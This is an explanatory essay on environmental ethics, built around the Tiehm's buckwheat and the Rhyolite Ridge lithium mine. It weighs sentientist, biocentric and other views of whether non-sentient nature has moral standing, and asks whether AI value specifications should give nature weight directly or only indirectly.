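# Whether ecosystems, species and other non-sentient nature should count in the values of AI

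## The question and the terms it needs

Environmental ethics is the study of what people owe to the natural world. Nearly everyone in the field agrees that it is wrong to make animals suffer needlessly. They disagree about things that probably feel nothing, such as plants, species, rivers and forests. Some philosophers hold that these matter for their own sake, and many Indigenous traditions and a growing number of laws treat them that way. Others hold that only beings with experiences can matter for their own sake, so a river or a flower deserves protection only because of what it does for those beings. The dispute is now relevant to artificial intelligence because the companies that build AI systems have to decide what values to give those systems.

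### A wildflower above a lithium deposit

Tiehm's buckwheat (*Eriogonum tiehmii*) is a useful example for this debate. This herb, a couple of inches tall with blue-grey leaves and pale yellow flowers, grows wild only at Rhyolite Ridge in Esmeralda County, Nevada. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered Species Status and Designation of Critical Habitat for Tiehm's Buckwheat* (2022), the federal rule that gave the plant legal protection, describes a single population in eight patches together covering about 10 acres (4 hectares). The plant needs the thin, alkaline soil that forms directly from a layer of rock rich in lithium and boron, so a mining company would like to dig up the ground it grows on.

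The exact number of plants is unknown. A full count in 2021 found 15,757. Surveyors who sampled strips of ground that same year estimated 22,399, and sampling in 2022 to 2024 gave estimates of 28,000 to 29,000, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Biological Opinion for the Rhyolite Ridge Lithium-Boron Mine Project* (2024). In 2021, the only year when surveyors used both methods, the sampling estimate was about 40 percent higher than the full count, so the more recent estimates may also be too high.

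In December 2022 the Service listed the plant as endangered, which under American law means in danger of extinction throughout all or a significant part of its range. It also designated 910 acres as critical habitat, made up of the 10 acres where the plant grows and a wide margin that shelters the insects that pollinate it. Federal agencies must consult the Service before approving a project likely to harm the plant or this land.

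The project belongs to Ioneer, an Australian mining company. Its 2020 plan would have destroyed four of the eight patches and, once mining ended, left them under a lake. Ioneer offered to transplant the roughly 8,450 plants in the way. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service doubted this would work, because the neighbouring soil does not suit the plant's early stages of life and rodents had eaten almost all the seedlings in a trial planting within two weeks. Ioneer has since redrawn the plan more than once. The version the government approved in October 2024 avoids all the ground where the plant grows, but it still disturbs 191 acres of the critical habitat, about a fifth, and puts a quarry about 960 feet deep close to several of the patches.

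Conservationists and the government disagree about whether the plant can survive that. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Seeks to Overturn Court Ruling Upholding Nevada Lithium Mine* (2026), a press release from one of the groups that sued to stop the mine, cites "numerous studies" which found that the mine would drive the plant to extinction, but names none of them. The government's biologists concluded the opposite. In March 2026 a federal judge, Cristina Silva, ruled that the government's agencies had "rationally determined" that the mine was unlikely to jeopardize the plant, as Bloomberg Government's *Nevada Lithium Mine Approval Survives Environmental Challenge* (2026) reported. Her ruling concerns how the agencies reasoned, and their forecast could still be wrong. The size of the loss is also unclear. Silva put it at 4.9 percent of the critical habitat, according to AP's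 *Nevada lithium mine clears major hurdle despite conservationists' worries for rare wildflower*, but the 191 acres imply a fifth. AP does not explain the gap, though the company's duty to restore some of the ground afterwards may account for part of it.

The groups appealed in April, as Kitco's *Environmentalists appeal judge’s ruling for ioneer’s Nevada lithium project* (2026) reports. According to Ioneer's *Rhyolite Ridge Newsletter* (2026), by August the mine had all its federal permits and a US$996 million government loan, but the company had not made its final investment decision or begun construction, and the appeal was still pending.

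### What would be lost

If the plaintiffs are right and the plant dies out, it is hard to say who would be worse off. The Center for Biological Diversity says the mine could harm bighorn sheep, golden eagles, dozens of springs that could go dry and sites sacred to the Western Shoshone people. But those harms come from the pit, the trucks and the pumping of groundwater, and they would be just as bad if the buckwheat had never existed. Losing the flower itself would affect insects more directly. Researchers who surveyed the patches in 2020 collected 1,898 insects, mites and spiders from 129 species, a remarkable number for ground dominated by a single herb. It is an open question whether any of these animals feel anything.

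Changing the story helps us consider the plant alone. In the new version, Ioneer abandons its project, and a few years later a drought wipes out the buckwheat. The bees move on to other flowers, the sheep don't notice, and the few botanists who cared have all retired. Has the world lost anything that mattered for its own sake?

The answer depends on what kind of value the plant has. A thing has *instrumental value* if it is good because of what it brings about. The lithium has a great deal. Ioneer's managing director told AP that the mine would yield enough for around 400,000 electric vehicles a year. The buckwheat has some too, since it feeds insects, interests scientists and pleases people who like wildflowers. *Intrinsic value* is the value a thing has for its own sake, whatever it brings about. If the buckwheat has only instrumental value, the decision depends on which option brings more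 benefit, and ten acres of wildflowers will usually bring less than a lithium mine.

An entity has *moral standing* if it matters for its own sake, so that others must take it into account when they act. Human beings have it on almost every view. The most popular explanation is *sentience*, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. This explanation also covers many animals, but almost certainly not the buckwheat, which has no nervous system.

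Yet things can go well or badly for a buckwheat. Dust from passing trucks can slow a plant's photosynthesis, and in 2020 rodents, most likely ground squirrels, gnawed through the taproots of thousands of buckwheats and killed over a third of the population. That was bad for those plants in a way that nothing can be bad for a pebble. Philosophers say that a plant has a *good of its own*, a state of flourishing that it can reach or fail to reach whether or not it feels anything. Much of the argument about plants is about whether having a good of one's own is enough for moral standing or whether the capacity for experience is also required.

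The squirrel case also illustrates a disagreement about what the unit of concern should be. The squirrels killed a great many buckwheat plants, but the species survived. If instead every living buckwheat reached old age but a run of dry springs stopped them all from setting seed, the species would go extinct without any plant dying early. *Individualism* is the view that only single organisms can matter for their own sake, and an individualist who cares about plants will think the squirrels did far more harm than the dry springs would. *Holism* is the view that wholes made of organisms, such as species and ecosystems, can matter too. A holist can think the extinction would be much worse.

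These distinctions yield the main positions in the debate.

| View | What matters for its own sake | What the extinction of Tiehm's buckwheat would amount to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropocentrism | Humans alone, or humans always first | A loss to people who study, enjoy, revere or might one day use the plant |
| Sentientism | All sentient beings, and only they | A loss to those people, and to any animals that need the plant and can feel; no loss to the plant |
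| Biocentrism | Every living organism, sentient or not | A harm to each plant that dies early; the end of the species adds nothing more, unless one is also a holist |
| Ecocentrism | Wholes such as species and ecosystems | A loss in itself, even if no single plant died before its time |
| Relational views | Bonds such as kinship and care, and the places and beings they join | The breaking of a bond, and perhaps a failure in people's duties to the place |

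The table sorts reasons, not positions for or against the mine. An anthropocentrist who thinks future chemists may need the plant could oppose the mine, and an ecocentrist who thinks lithium will save other ecosystems from climate change could support it. But in the version of the story where the buckwheat dies unnoticed, neither the anthropocentrist nor the sentientist has any reason to regret its loss.

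Relational views are the hardest to fit into the table, because *relational value* lies in a relationship with a place or being and cannot be found by examining the plant alone. The Western Shoshone Defense Project, which joined the lawsuit, describes Cave Spring, less than a mile from the planned pit, as "a site of intergenerational transmission of cultural and spiritual knowledge". In the same press release, its director, Fermina Stevens, speaks of a love for the land that comes down through generations of ceremony. She is talking about the whole ridge, including the flower. Treating this love as a benefit from a cultural service that the land supplies, as an economist might, would misdescribe it, much as it would be wrong to say that a grandmother is valuable for the grandmothering she provides. ICT, an Indigenous news outlet, reports in *Judge upholds BLM approval of Rhyolite Ridge lithium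 mine* that Ioneer says it has worked with tribal representatives to "responsibly develop" the project.

### Value, wrongs and rights

People who defend a plant like this one often say together that it is valuable, that destroying it would wrong it, and that it ought to have rights. Each of these claims needs its own argument.

Someone who says that the buckwheat has intrinsic value is saying that the world is better for having it. That gives everyone a reason to protect it, but the reason need not be a duty *to the plant*. Similarly, a person may well think that a cave painting is worth keeping even if nobody will ever see it again, yet find it odd to say that a vandal had wronged the painting.

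The claim that people can wrong the buckwheat is stronger. It means that people have duties to the buckwheat itself, as they do to anything with moral standing. This makes sense only if things can go better or worse for the plant, so arguments about standing often concern whether an entity has a good of its own. A single plant fairly clearly does. A species is a harder case, because it isn't obvious what its flourishing would be beyond that of its members. Writers who say that species or ecosystems "matter for their own sake" don't always make clear whether they mean that these wholes have intrinsic value or that people can wrong them. An argument for intrinsic value doesn't by itself establish that anyone has wronged a species.

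Legal rights are different again, because a legislature or a court can create them for many reasons. The company Ioneer has what lawyers call *legal personhood*, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, but hardly anyone concludes from this that companies matter for their own sake. Moral standing doesn't imply a need for legal rights either, since a person can believe that sheep have moral standing and still think that a well-enforced cruelty statute would do more for them than rights would.

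The buckwheat has legal protection but no legal rights. The Endangered Species Act places duties on government agencies and on people. Congress justified the Act in its opening section on anthropocentric grounds, citing the value of species to the nation and its people. When conservationists thought the agencies had failed in their duties, three organisations sued in their own names. (Lawyers call a party's entitlement to bring a case "standing", which is unrelated to moral standing.) Under *rights of nature*, a legal approach several countries have adopted in some form, the flower or the ridge itself would have rights, and a human representative would go to court on its behalf.

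### Where AI comes in

A *value specification* is the set of written principles, training data and training targets that a developer uses to set what an AI system should care about. Whether it should mention nature, and on what terms, is a practical question, because people already ask AI systems for advice about land, mining and farming and increasingly let them carry out the decisions. Rhyolite Ridge is due to use autonomous haulage, according to International Mining's *Ioneer signals progress on Rhyolite Ridge lithium boron project* (2026). A driverless truck on a fixed route doesn't choose where the road goes, but a planning system may. Ioneer had earlier planned to run the haul road right beside some of the buckwheat patches, but moved it to the other side of the quarry after talks with regulators. Suppose an AI agent had planned the route, that it had been told to keep costs down, and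 that no instruction or law mentioned the buckwheat. It would have had a reason to take the longer route only if its value specification had supplied one. A developer could do that by *indirect counting*, which protects nature for the sake of humans and animals, or by *direct counting*, which gives nature some weight of its own. With indirect counting, the case for the detour depends on finding some person or animal that would be worse off without the buckwheat. Direct counting would give the agent some reason to avoid the plants even if no person or animal would be worse off, and the developer would have to decide how much extra road that reason justifies.

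## Why experience might be required for moral standing

Sentientists would leave the buckwheat's own good out of the haul-road decision, for reasons that fit into four lines:

1. An entity matters for its own sake only if it has interests, meaning a stake in what happens to it.
2. An entity has interests only if things can go better or worse for it from its own point of view.
3. Only sentient beings have a point of view of that kind.
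4. So only sentient beings have moral standing.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks people can wrong a buckwheat has to reject at least one of them.

### Feinberg's interest principle

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the argument its best-known form in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974). His interest principle holds that the beings that can have rights are those that have interests or can come to have them. He argued that someone must be able to represent a holder of rights, and nobody can speak up for a being that has no interests. A holder of rights must also be able to benefit from them, and nothing can benefit or harm a being without interests.

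His example of such a thing is the Taj Mahal. People may have a duty to maintain it, but they do so for the sake of national pride and art lovers, not for the building's "own true welfare". A dog, by contrast, can go hungry, and a trustee managing money left to it must make sure the dog gets what it is due.

Feinberg was writing about rights, and a being might matter morally without having any rights. His point about representation matters mainly for the law, but his point about benefit also applies to moral standing, because it is hard to see how anyone could owe consideration to a thing that nothing can help or hurt.

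That makes premise 1 fairly safe if "interest" means only a stake in what happens, but less safe if the word is defined to include feeling. Routley and Routley's *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979) criticizes opponents who define "moral" or "value" so that only humans qualify and then treat the definition as beyond challenge. The paper attacks anthropocentrism, but a sentientist who says that plants have no interests because interests are by definition felt makes the same mistake. Premise 2 needs a separate argument.

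### A plant short of water

Feinberg knew that plants were an awkward case. He said that mere things have no good of their own because they lack wishes and drives, and also "latent tendencies, direction of growth, and natural fulfillments". A buckwheat plant has a direction of growth, so it isn't a mere thing on this description, and Feinberg agreed that plants are not mere things. But he argued that interests are made out of desires and aims, and that a creature can only desire something if it has at least a rudimentary belief about it. Plants have no beliefs, so in his view they have no desires and therefore no interests.

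Feinberg distinguished two meanings of "need". A car needs oil to run, but going without oil isn't bad for the car, whereas going without a meal is bad for a child. He thought a tree in a drought needs water in the way a car needs oil, and that people decide what a plant's functions are. For example, when gardeners pinch off dead flowers so that a bush will bloom again, they say the bush is flourishing, even though they have stopped it from making seeds. Feinberg thought the gardeners' interest in flowers was flourishing, rather than any interest of the bush.

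Feinberg's gardening example works against him. He can say that the gardener frustrates the bush's own tendency to make seeds only if he knows what that tendency is apart from anything people want. Wild plants are an even harder case for him, since the buckwheat was putting down roots and setting seed long before anyone took an interest in it. A botanist who reports that a wild population is doing badly means this literally, though Feinberg dismissed talk of flourishing weeds as irony or metaphor.

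Sentientists do better to admit that drought is bad for a plant but deny that this kind of badness gives anyone a reason to act for the plant's sake. This view is compatible with the classification in *What is sentience?*, in which plants can literally die, unlike rocks and machines, but there is nothing it feels like to be a plant.

*The Environment*, a chapter of Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics*, discusses a proposed dam, loosely modelled on a real plan for the Franklin River in Tasmania. The dam would bring jobs and electricity, but it would flood a valley where some of the Huon pines are more than a thousand years old. Singer counts the loss to hikers, scientists and all later generations, and adds the interests of the animals that would drown or lose their homes. He then asks whether the flooding would destroy anything of value that he has not yet counted. He argues that it makes sense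 to ask what drowning is like for a possum, even if people can only guess, but not what it is like for a pine to have its roots flooded, because the pine has no experience to guess about.

### Why a point of view might matter so much

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers tries to test directly whether experience matters for moral standing. He imagines a runaway trolley that will hit either one conscious human or five "philosophical zombies". A zombie is as much like a human as possible, so it talks, makes plans and recoils from fire, but it has no experiences. Chalmers would save the human, and he reports that many people agree, though not everyone does.

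The case bears on plants because a zombie lacks experience but is otherwise much more complex than any plant. If five zombies count for less than one person, experience matters a great deal. It's harder to say whether zombies count for nothing. When Chalmers imagines a choice between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, he no longer has a clear intuition. In practice he would let the chicken die, partly because he isn't sure enough of his view to risk such a large disaster. He also says that if a tree can have some standing, a zombie presumably can too. So the zombie cases strongly support the claim that experience matters, but give much weaker support to the claim that nothing matters without it.

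Chalmers suggests, in what he calls a speculative explanation, that things mean something only to conscious beings, and so can be valuable in the full sense only for them. A plant in a drought loses its leaves and then dies, but these losses mean nothing to the plant. This is probably the best reason for accepting premise 2. But Chalmers leaves open that a being could have a lesser kind of welfare that means nothing to it. A biocentrist can reply that plants have this lesser kind, and that nobody has shown why it shouldn't count at all.

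Chalmers thinks premise 3 is wrong as it stands, because sentience is too narrow a requirement. His counterexample is a "philosophical Vulcan", a being that thinks, perceives and pursues projects such as advancing science, but never feels pleasure, pain, joy or sorrow. Vulcans are conscious but not sentient, and Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. Declan Smithies, a philosopher who defends the narrower view, suggests that people are confusing moral standing with the kind of importance a forest has, which comes from its effects on others. Chalmers answers that the killing would be about as bad if it affected nobody else.

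Smithies offers his own counterexample, a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. He thinks it has no standing because nothing could make its life better or worse. Chalmers is unsure. If Chalmers is right about Vulcans, the strict form of sentientism is false, and its defenders should require consciousness instead. The buckwheat would still lack standing under that requirement if it has no experiences at all.

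### A patient who will never wake

If moral standing requires experience, a human being who has permanently lost it should be in the same position as a plant. Feinberg accepted this, "shocking as it may at first seem". A patient with irreversible brain damage and no awareness no longer has interests, he wrote, so if redwoods can't have rights, neither can the patient. There may still be a duty to keep the patient alive, for example to spare the feelings of others, but it isn't a duty to the patient.

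Many people will find this hard to accept, because they think a nurse who mutilated such a patient would wrong the patient even if nobody found out. Sentientists can explain much of that reaction. Unlike a tree, the patient once had a point of view, and probably had wishes about how others should treat the body. Feinberg himself argued that some interests outlive their owner's awareness, which is why promises to the dying still bind after the death, and he made an exception for patients who had left instructions.

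A closer parallel to the tree would be a child born without any capacity for consciousness and with no prospect of gaining it. Anyone who thinks that people can wrong such a child must either give up the claim that standing requires experience or say that being human is enough by itself. Sentientists can't easily say that being human is enough, because they reject appeals to species membership when discussing animals. To be consistent, they have to say that people's duties concerning the child are owed to the parents and others who care about the child.

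### Whether feeling exists for the sake of life

Kenneth Goodpaster, in *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978), proposed that being alive is enough for moral standing. He observed that sentience looks like an adaptation that helps animals detect and avoid threats to their lives. To him, this suggested, but did not prove, that feeling is secondary to life. It would be odd to value a warning system and ignore what it protects. Goodpaster also thought that trees plainly have an interest in staying alive, given how they maintain and heal themselves.

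Sentientists answer that a trait's evolved function doesn't settle its value. Parental love presumably spread because it helped our ancestors leave descendants, but hardly anyone thinks love is valuable only as a means to having more descendants. Taken one step further, Goodpaster's reasoning would also count against the importance of life. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, and many organisms die in the process. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns once and dies within weeks, but this doesn't show that the salmon's life is less important than its genes.

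Migraines are a more direct test, because a migraine can be agony without being a sign of any threat to life. Such a migraine seems bad because of how it feels. If pain mattered only as a warning, it would be a mere nuisance.

So the evolutionary argument doesn't show that life is what ultimately matters. Defenders of plants can make better use of a distinction Goodpaster drew in the same paper, between whether something counts and how much it counts. He held only that living things deserve some consideration, which may be so slight that ordinary human needs outweigh it. He could therefore accept that pulling up a carrot is nothing like killing a dog, a belief that often leads people to deny that plants have standing. The distinction removes one reason for rejecting his view, but a positive reason for counting plants has to come from elsewhere, such as Paul Taylor's later theory, which is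 based on the good of each organism.

### The last man

The most famous challenge to the sentientist argument is a thought experiment published in 1973 by the philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan. He imagined that the last human survivor of a worldwide collapse "lays about him, eliminating, as far as he can, every living thing". The killing can be assumed to be painless. According to *The Last Man* (Lamb, 2018), Routley was targeting a principle he took to lie at the core of Western ethics, that people may do as they wish provided they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. If the principle is true, the last man does nothing wrong. Routley thought the man obviously does act wrongly, so the principle must be false.

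The man may seem wicked only because he destroys things for fun, so Routley added a version with a large final generation that radiation has left unable to have children. These last people humanely kill every wild animal, farm all the arable land and replace the remaining forests with quarries or plantations. They do so for everyday reasons, perhaps to meet reasonable needs or to keep busy so that they don't dwell on their extinction. Routley thought that they too behave badly.

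A sentientist can agree with Routley about both stories, because the victims include animals, and even a painless death deprives an animal of the rest of its life. The example as he told it therefore counts against anthropocentrism but not against sentientism. A test of sentientism would need a version without animals.

Suppose the last man lives among forests and meadows on an Earth where no other creature can feel anything, and he burns it all. Suppose also that no new animals would have evolved from the plants and microbes he destroys, since a sentientist could object for their sake. If the fire still seems wrong, the reason can't be any loss to a sentient being. But it could be the harm to each plant, the loss of species, the damage to ecosystems or the destruction of a beautiful landscape. To isolate the harm to an individual plant, imagine instead that the man kills one dandelion by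 stepping on it behind a shed, with millions of others growing nearby. The dandelion loses its life, as a redwood would in the fire. Many readers will probably feel less sense of wrongdoing in this case, which suggests that the fire seemed wrong mostly because of the forest's beauty, age or scale.

In a further version of the case, the plants are gone too, leaving only bare rock, and the last man blows up a sandstone arch. The arch has no good of its own, so anyone who still objects may be responding to a loss of value, but not to a wrong done to the arch. Works of art can provoke the same response. Lamb recounts that Routley's colleague Stanley Benn imagined everyone was doomed to die next Christmas Day, and thought that a person who cared about art would feel additional regret if great works perished too.

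A reader who reacts to the forest, the arch and the painting in the same way therefore has some evidence that they all have intrinsic value, but no evidence that any of them has moral standing. In 1973 Routley concluded only that the old principle was inadequate and that a new ethic would have to judge some acts on "environmental grounds". He denied that his view committed anyone to rights for trees, and Lamb points out that he didn't yet mention intrinsic value.

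### Explaining the reaction without value in nature

Perhaps the only thing wrong with the last man's act is that it reveals a bad character. The philosopher Roman Altshuler discusses environmental virtue ethics, which bases the limits on how people may treat nature on features of human beings rather than of nature. On such a view, readers are condemning the last man's callousness or arrogance. But it is hard to explain why his attitude is a vice if the things he destroys have no value. A person who happily shreds old newspapers isn't callous. A sentientist can reply that a taste for destroying living things usually goes with a dangerous indifference to suffering. That would explain a dislike of the man, but it wouldn't make his last act wrong, and it hardly applies to the last people, who act without malice.

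In *The moral value of wilderness*, Janna Thompson gives a different explanation of the last people case. She argues that people who value wild places as heritage, and feel connected to the creatures in them, should want them to thrive after humans are gone. Although the last people can't hand anything on, they can still fail to respect what they inherited. This relational explanation fits human attachments to landscapes well, but it would have less force for a last man who had never felt such an attachment.

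Another suspicion is that readers imagine themselves in the scene. To judge an unseen forest they have to picture it, and they picture it from a particular viewpoint, in colours that would please a visitor. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore faced this problem in 1903, when he compared an exceedingly beautiful world with a heap of filth and stipulated that no human could ever see either. He held that it was still better for the beautiful world to exist. He later changed his mind, and by 1942, as Lamb reports, he thought that no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having an experience. The suspicion is strongest for judgments about beauty and weaker for those about a tree's death, since readers can believe that a tree has died without imagining how it looked.

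Robert Elliot, an early critic of the example, thought that people could give nature value without being there to see it. If Routley wanted stands of mountain ash to survive until 2078, a preference utilitarian, who aims at satisfying desires, could count their survival as good even if nobody was left to enjoy it. Routley had already objected to basing value on human preferences, writing that the survival of the blue whale shouldn't have to depend on "what humans know or what they see on television". This is a good objection, because if most people came to prefer car parks to forests, Elliot's utilitarian would have to favour car parks too.

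The intuition may also be unreliable in this case. In ordinary life, people who burn down forests nearly always hurt somebody or destroy something that others wanted. A reaction formed in those conditions may persist when a philosopher stipulates that there are no victims. That probably explains part of the story's force, but sentientists who give this reply weaken their own arguments from zombies and Vulcans. Those cases are much further from ordinary life than a man setting fire to a forest, so anyone who distrusts intuitions about strange cases has to distrust intuitions about them too.

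Researchers in Singapore randomly assigned a representative sample of 1,508 people to one of two last-human scenarios. The best predictor of a felt duty to conserve nature for the future was whether people saw *sentient* beings as valuable in themselves. This is a correlation, but it fits the suspicion that much of the force of Routley's original story comes from the animals. But in five other studies, psychologists found that people sometimes think harming natural and cultural objects is wrong for the objects' own sake, whether or not they believe the objects can think or feel.

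Don Mannison, who didn't share Routley's intuition, objected that a survey could show how people tend to respond but not which response is right. In *Why there is no evidence for the intrinsic value of non-humans* (2011), Toby Svoboda argues that for any world where nature supposedly has intrinsic value, we can conceive of another that looks exactly the same but where nature lacks it. He concludes that no observation could be evidence for such value unless people have a special faculty for perceiving it. Pho and Thompson reply in *Saving the Last Person from Radical Scepticism* (2023) that this leaves us uncertain at most, and that some natural entities would have intrinsic value if anything does.

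Svoboda's argument also threatens to prove too much, because one can equally conceive of a world that looks just like ours in which human suffering doesn't matter. Sentientists can at least say that people know their own pain is bad from experiencing it. This is an advantage for their view, but it supports the claim that experience is *sufficient* for mattering without establishing that it is necessary.

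### If plants could feel

All of this assumes that plants have no experiences, which a few researchers dispute. In *Plant sentience?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2023) raised the possibility that plants are sentient, drawing parallels with research on animals. Robinson, Blatt and colleagues (2023), including the plant biologist Lincoln Taiz, replied in *Plants lack the functional neurotransmitters and signaling pathways required for sentience* that the published evidence didn't support the claims. Calvo and Segundo-Ortin responded in *Plant sentience revisited*, from Calvo's MINT Lab at the University of Murcia, warning against holding plants to a different standard from animals. That warning is fair, but complex behaviour alone is weak evidence of feeling, and the case for plant sentience remains thin. If it became convincing, the sentientist argument would protect the buckwheat without any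 change. A single plant might still count for very little, depending on what it could feel, but there are so many plants that farming, logging and mowing would all need a new justification. Rivers and rocks would still have no standing on this view, and neither would a species apart from its members.

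## Biocentrism and the moral standing of every living organism

Biocentrism gives moral standing to every living organism, so it doesn't depend on showing that plants feel anything. Its pioneer in Western ethics was Albert Schweitzer, the Alsatian theologian and physician who coined the phrase "reverence for life". In *The Ethic of Reverence for Life*, an excerpt from his *Civilization and Ethics* (1923), Schweitzer began with the idea that people can each recognize themselves as "life which wills to live" among other life that wills the same. He concluded that people owe all other life the reverence they have for their own. He wrote that an ethical person doesn't ask how far a creature can feel, tears no leaf from a tree, and on summer evenings works in a stuffy room with the window shut so that insects won't burn in the lamp.

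Schweitzer allowed killing when necessary. A farmer may mow a thousand flowers to feed his cows, but on the way home he mustn't knock the head off a single roadside flower for fun. Schweitzer gave no test of necessity, though, and the farmer could presumably keep fewer cows. His starting point is also weak for plants, since people know their own will to live from the inside but have no such evidence about a flower's. Martin (1993), in *Rethinking Reverence for Life*, finds four faults in Schweitzer's ethic: anthropomorphism, pantheism, excessive subjectivity and "guilt mongering". Schweitzer's ethical person also won't shatter an ice crystal, which isn't alive, so reverence for life can't fully explain his examples.

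### Taylor's theory

The American philosopher Paul Taylor tried to reach a similar conclusion without claiming that plants have a will. He set out his theory in the article *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981) and developed it in the book *Respect for Nature* (1986).

Taylor described each organism as a *teleological centre of life*, meaning a unified system whose processes aim at its own survival and reproduction. A buckwheat doesn't intend anything, but its roots, leaves and flowers work together in ways that keep it alive and produce seed. An observer can therefore tell what helps or harms the plant without asking what anyone wants from it. One of Taylor's examples is a bulldozer that crushes the roots of a tree. He assumed that trees have no knowledge, desires or feelings, and thought it obvious that the bulldozer harms the tree all the same. (Critics reply that a guided missile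 has goals too.)

This establishes only that a tree has a good of its own. Taylor wanted to show that it also has *inherent worth*, meaning that every moral agent must give the tree's good some weight and that its flourishing is worth pursuing for the tree's sake. This is, in effect, moral standing. Taylor admitted that inherent worth does not follow logically from having a good. A person can say without contradiction that a tree has a good of its own but no worth, and no scientist could prove that person wrong by examining the tree.

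To get across the gap, Taylor described a way of seeing the natural world that he called the biocentric outlook. It consists of four beliefs:

1. Humans belong to the Earth's community of life on the same terms as every other organism.
2. Living things form a web in which each depends on others to function well.
3. Every organism is a teleological centre of life, pursuing its own good in its own way.
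4. Humans are not inherently superior to other living things.

He argued that rational and well-informed people who pay close attention to living things will find these beliefs acceptable. He thought anyone who holds them will see respect as the only fitting attitude towards wild organisms. Respecting an organism involves protecting its good for its own sake, so people who respect it already treat it as having inherent worth.

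Taylor considered the fourth belief the most important. People who think humans are superior usually point to reason, creativity or moral freedom, and Taylor asked from whose standpoint these abilities are better. A human may be better than a monkey at mathematics, but the monkey is better at climbing trees, and each ability suits the life of the creature that has it. Ranking the monkey by its mathematics assumes that human standards are the right ones, which is the point in dispute. Moral goodness can't rank humans above other animals either, because only beings capable of moral choice can be morally good or bad. Some people say that humans have greater worth simply because they are human, whatever their abilities. Taylor compared this to the old belief that a nobleman was worth more than a peasant by birth.

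### From having a good to deserving respect

A sentientist can accept the first three beliefs, which are mostly biology. A plant pathologist may know in detail how wheat rust pursues its own good and still see no reason to respect it. The fourth belief doesn't supply a reason either. If humans aren't superior to buckwheats, that might be because neither has any worth.

Taylor could reply that nearly everyone already thinks humans have inherent worth, so denying human superiority extends this worth to all other living things. But sentientists base human worth on the capacity for experience, which mice have too, rather than on superiority to other species. Taylor answered that consciousness is valuable only to the creatures that use or enjoy it. Many organisms live good lives of their kind without it, he argued, so it is no advantage to an oak.

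An oak has a standpoint in the sense that a person can work out what is good for it and judge events accordingly, but not in the sense that matters to sentientists, since nothing is good or bad *to* the oak. Taylor showed that people can adopt the oak's standpoint in the first sense, but this doesn't give them a reason to do so.

Taylor's best defence is that ethics among humans has the same structure. The fact that someone is a person doesn't logically entail that others must respect them. Immanuel Kant and his followers reach that conclusion by viewing persons as beings who choose their own ends, and Taylor modelled his theory on theirs. Sentientists face a similar gap, because "this hurts her" doesn't entail "I ought to stop it". Every moral theory needs a starting point that the facts alone can't supply, so the gap between "is" and "ought" isn't a special problem for biocentrism. Sentientists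 do have a more secure starting point, the felt badness of pain. Taylor claimed only to have given a reasonable case for respecting an oak, not a proof, and his argument supports roughly that claim.

### Four duties and five priority principles

In Taylor's theory, people who respect nature have four duties towards wild organisms. *Nonmaleficence* is the duty not to harm them. *Noninterference* is the duty to leave them, and the ecosystems they live in, alone. *Fidelity* is the duty not to betray an animal's trust, as hunters do when they lure ducks with decoys. *Restitution* is the duty to make up for past wrongs.

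Taylor's rule of noninterference sets him apart from Schweitzer, who would stop to lift a stranded worm from the pavement back to the grass. Under that rule, the squirrels that gnawed the buckwheats wronged nobody, and botanists had no general duty to fence them out. The botanists might have had such a duty as restitution if people had already damaged the buckwheat population.

Since people can't live without harming other organisms, Taylor added five principles for resolving conflicts, which depend on a distinction between basic and nonbasic interests. An organism has a basic interest in what it needs to stay alive and healthy. For humans, Taylor included subsistence, security, autonomy and liberty. People have nonbasic interests in the particular things they happen to find worth pursuing.

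| Principle | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | An organism threatens someone's life or basic health | People may destroy it if they have tried to avoid the conflict and use the least harmful method |
| Proportionality | The human interest is nonbasic, and pursuing it treats wild organisms as mere tools | People must give up the project |
| Minimum wrong | The human interest is nonbasic but very important, and the harm is a side effect | People may go ahead, but only in the way that involves the fewest wrongs |
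| Distributive justice | Basic interests conflict, and the organisms are harmless | Each side gets a fair share |
| Restitutive justice | People have caused harm under minimum wrong or distributive justice | People must make amends in proportion to the harm |

### A hospital and a golf course

Suppose a town wants to clear a wild meadow full of orchids, beetles and voles to build a hospital. Nothing in the meadow threatens anyone, so self-defence doesn't apply. If the nearest hospital is hours away, the town's interest is surely basic, because people will die without treatment. The conflict then falls under distributive justice, and the town can't just take the whole meadow. Taylor suggested several ways of sharing, such as setting aside permanent habitat, fitting buildings into the landscape and taking turns with a piece of land. The town might build upwards on one corner and leave the rest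 wild. It would also owe restitution for the corner, perhaps by permanently protecting another meadow.

If the town already has a decent hospital and wants a better one, its interest looks nonbasic. Emmerman-Mazner (2012), in *Beyond the Basic/Nonbasic Interests Distinction*, a dissertation on conflicts between humans and other animals, lists hospitals, libraries and museums among the projects that Taylor treated as nonbasic but important. Minimum wrong applies because the project doesn't treat the orchids and voles as mere tools, since they are only in the way. The town must look for a less harmful site, such as a disused car park. If there is none, it may build on the meadow with as little damage as possible, but again it must make amends.

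Suppose the town wants a golf course instead. Golf isn't a basic interest, so the town can't appeal to distributive justice. The course isn't much like killing elephants for ivory, Taylor's standard example of treating wild creatures as tools, because golfers have no use for the orchids. This suggests that the course belongs with the library, under minimum wrong. The town would then have to ask whether golf matters so much that even people who respect nature wouldn't give it up. In most towns the answer is no, so the meadow would stay. In St Andrews, where golf has been central to town life for centuries, residents might say yes.

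But Taylor may have ruled out the golf course anyway. Emmerman-Mazner reports that he forbade clearing wild land for ski slopes and hiking trails because they serve nonmoral values, yet he allowed a town to turn a woodland into a public park. She finds no clear difference between the park and the trails, and it is hard to see one. So the principles usually protect the meadow from becoming a golf course, but it isn't clear which principle protects it.

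Emmerman-Mazner's harder case is whaling by the Makah, an Indigenous people of the Pacific Northwest. If the hunt treats whales as tools, proportionality forbids it however much it matters to the community, and puts it in the same class as shooting leopards for coats. If the hunt expresses respect for whales, it could fall under minimum wrong and be permissible. Emmerman-Mazner opposes the hunt but objects that Taylor's scheme takes no account of what the Makah would lose by giving it up.

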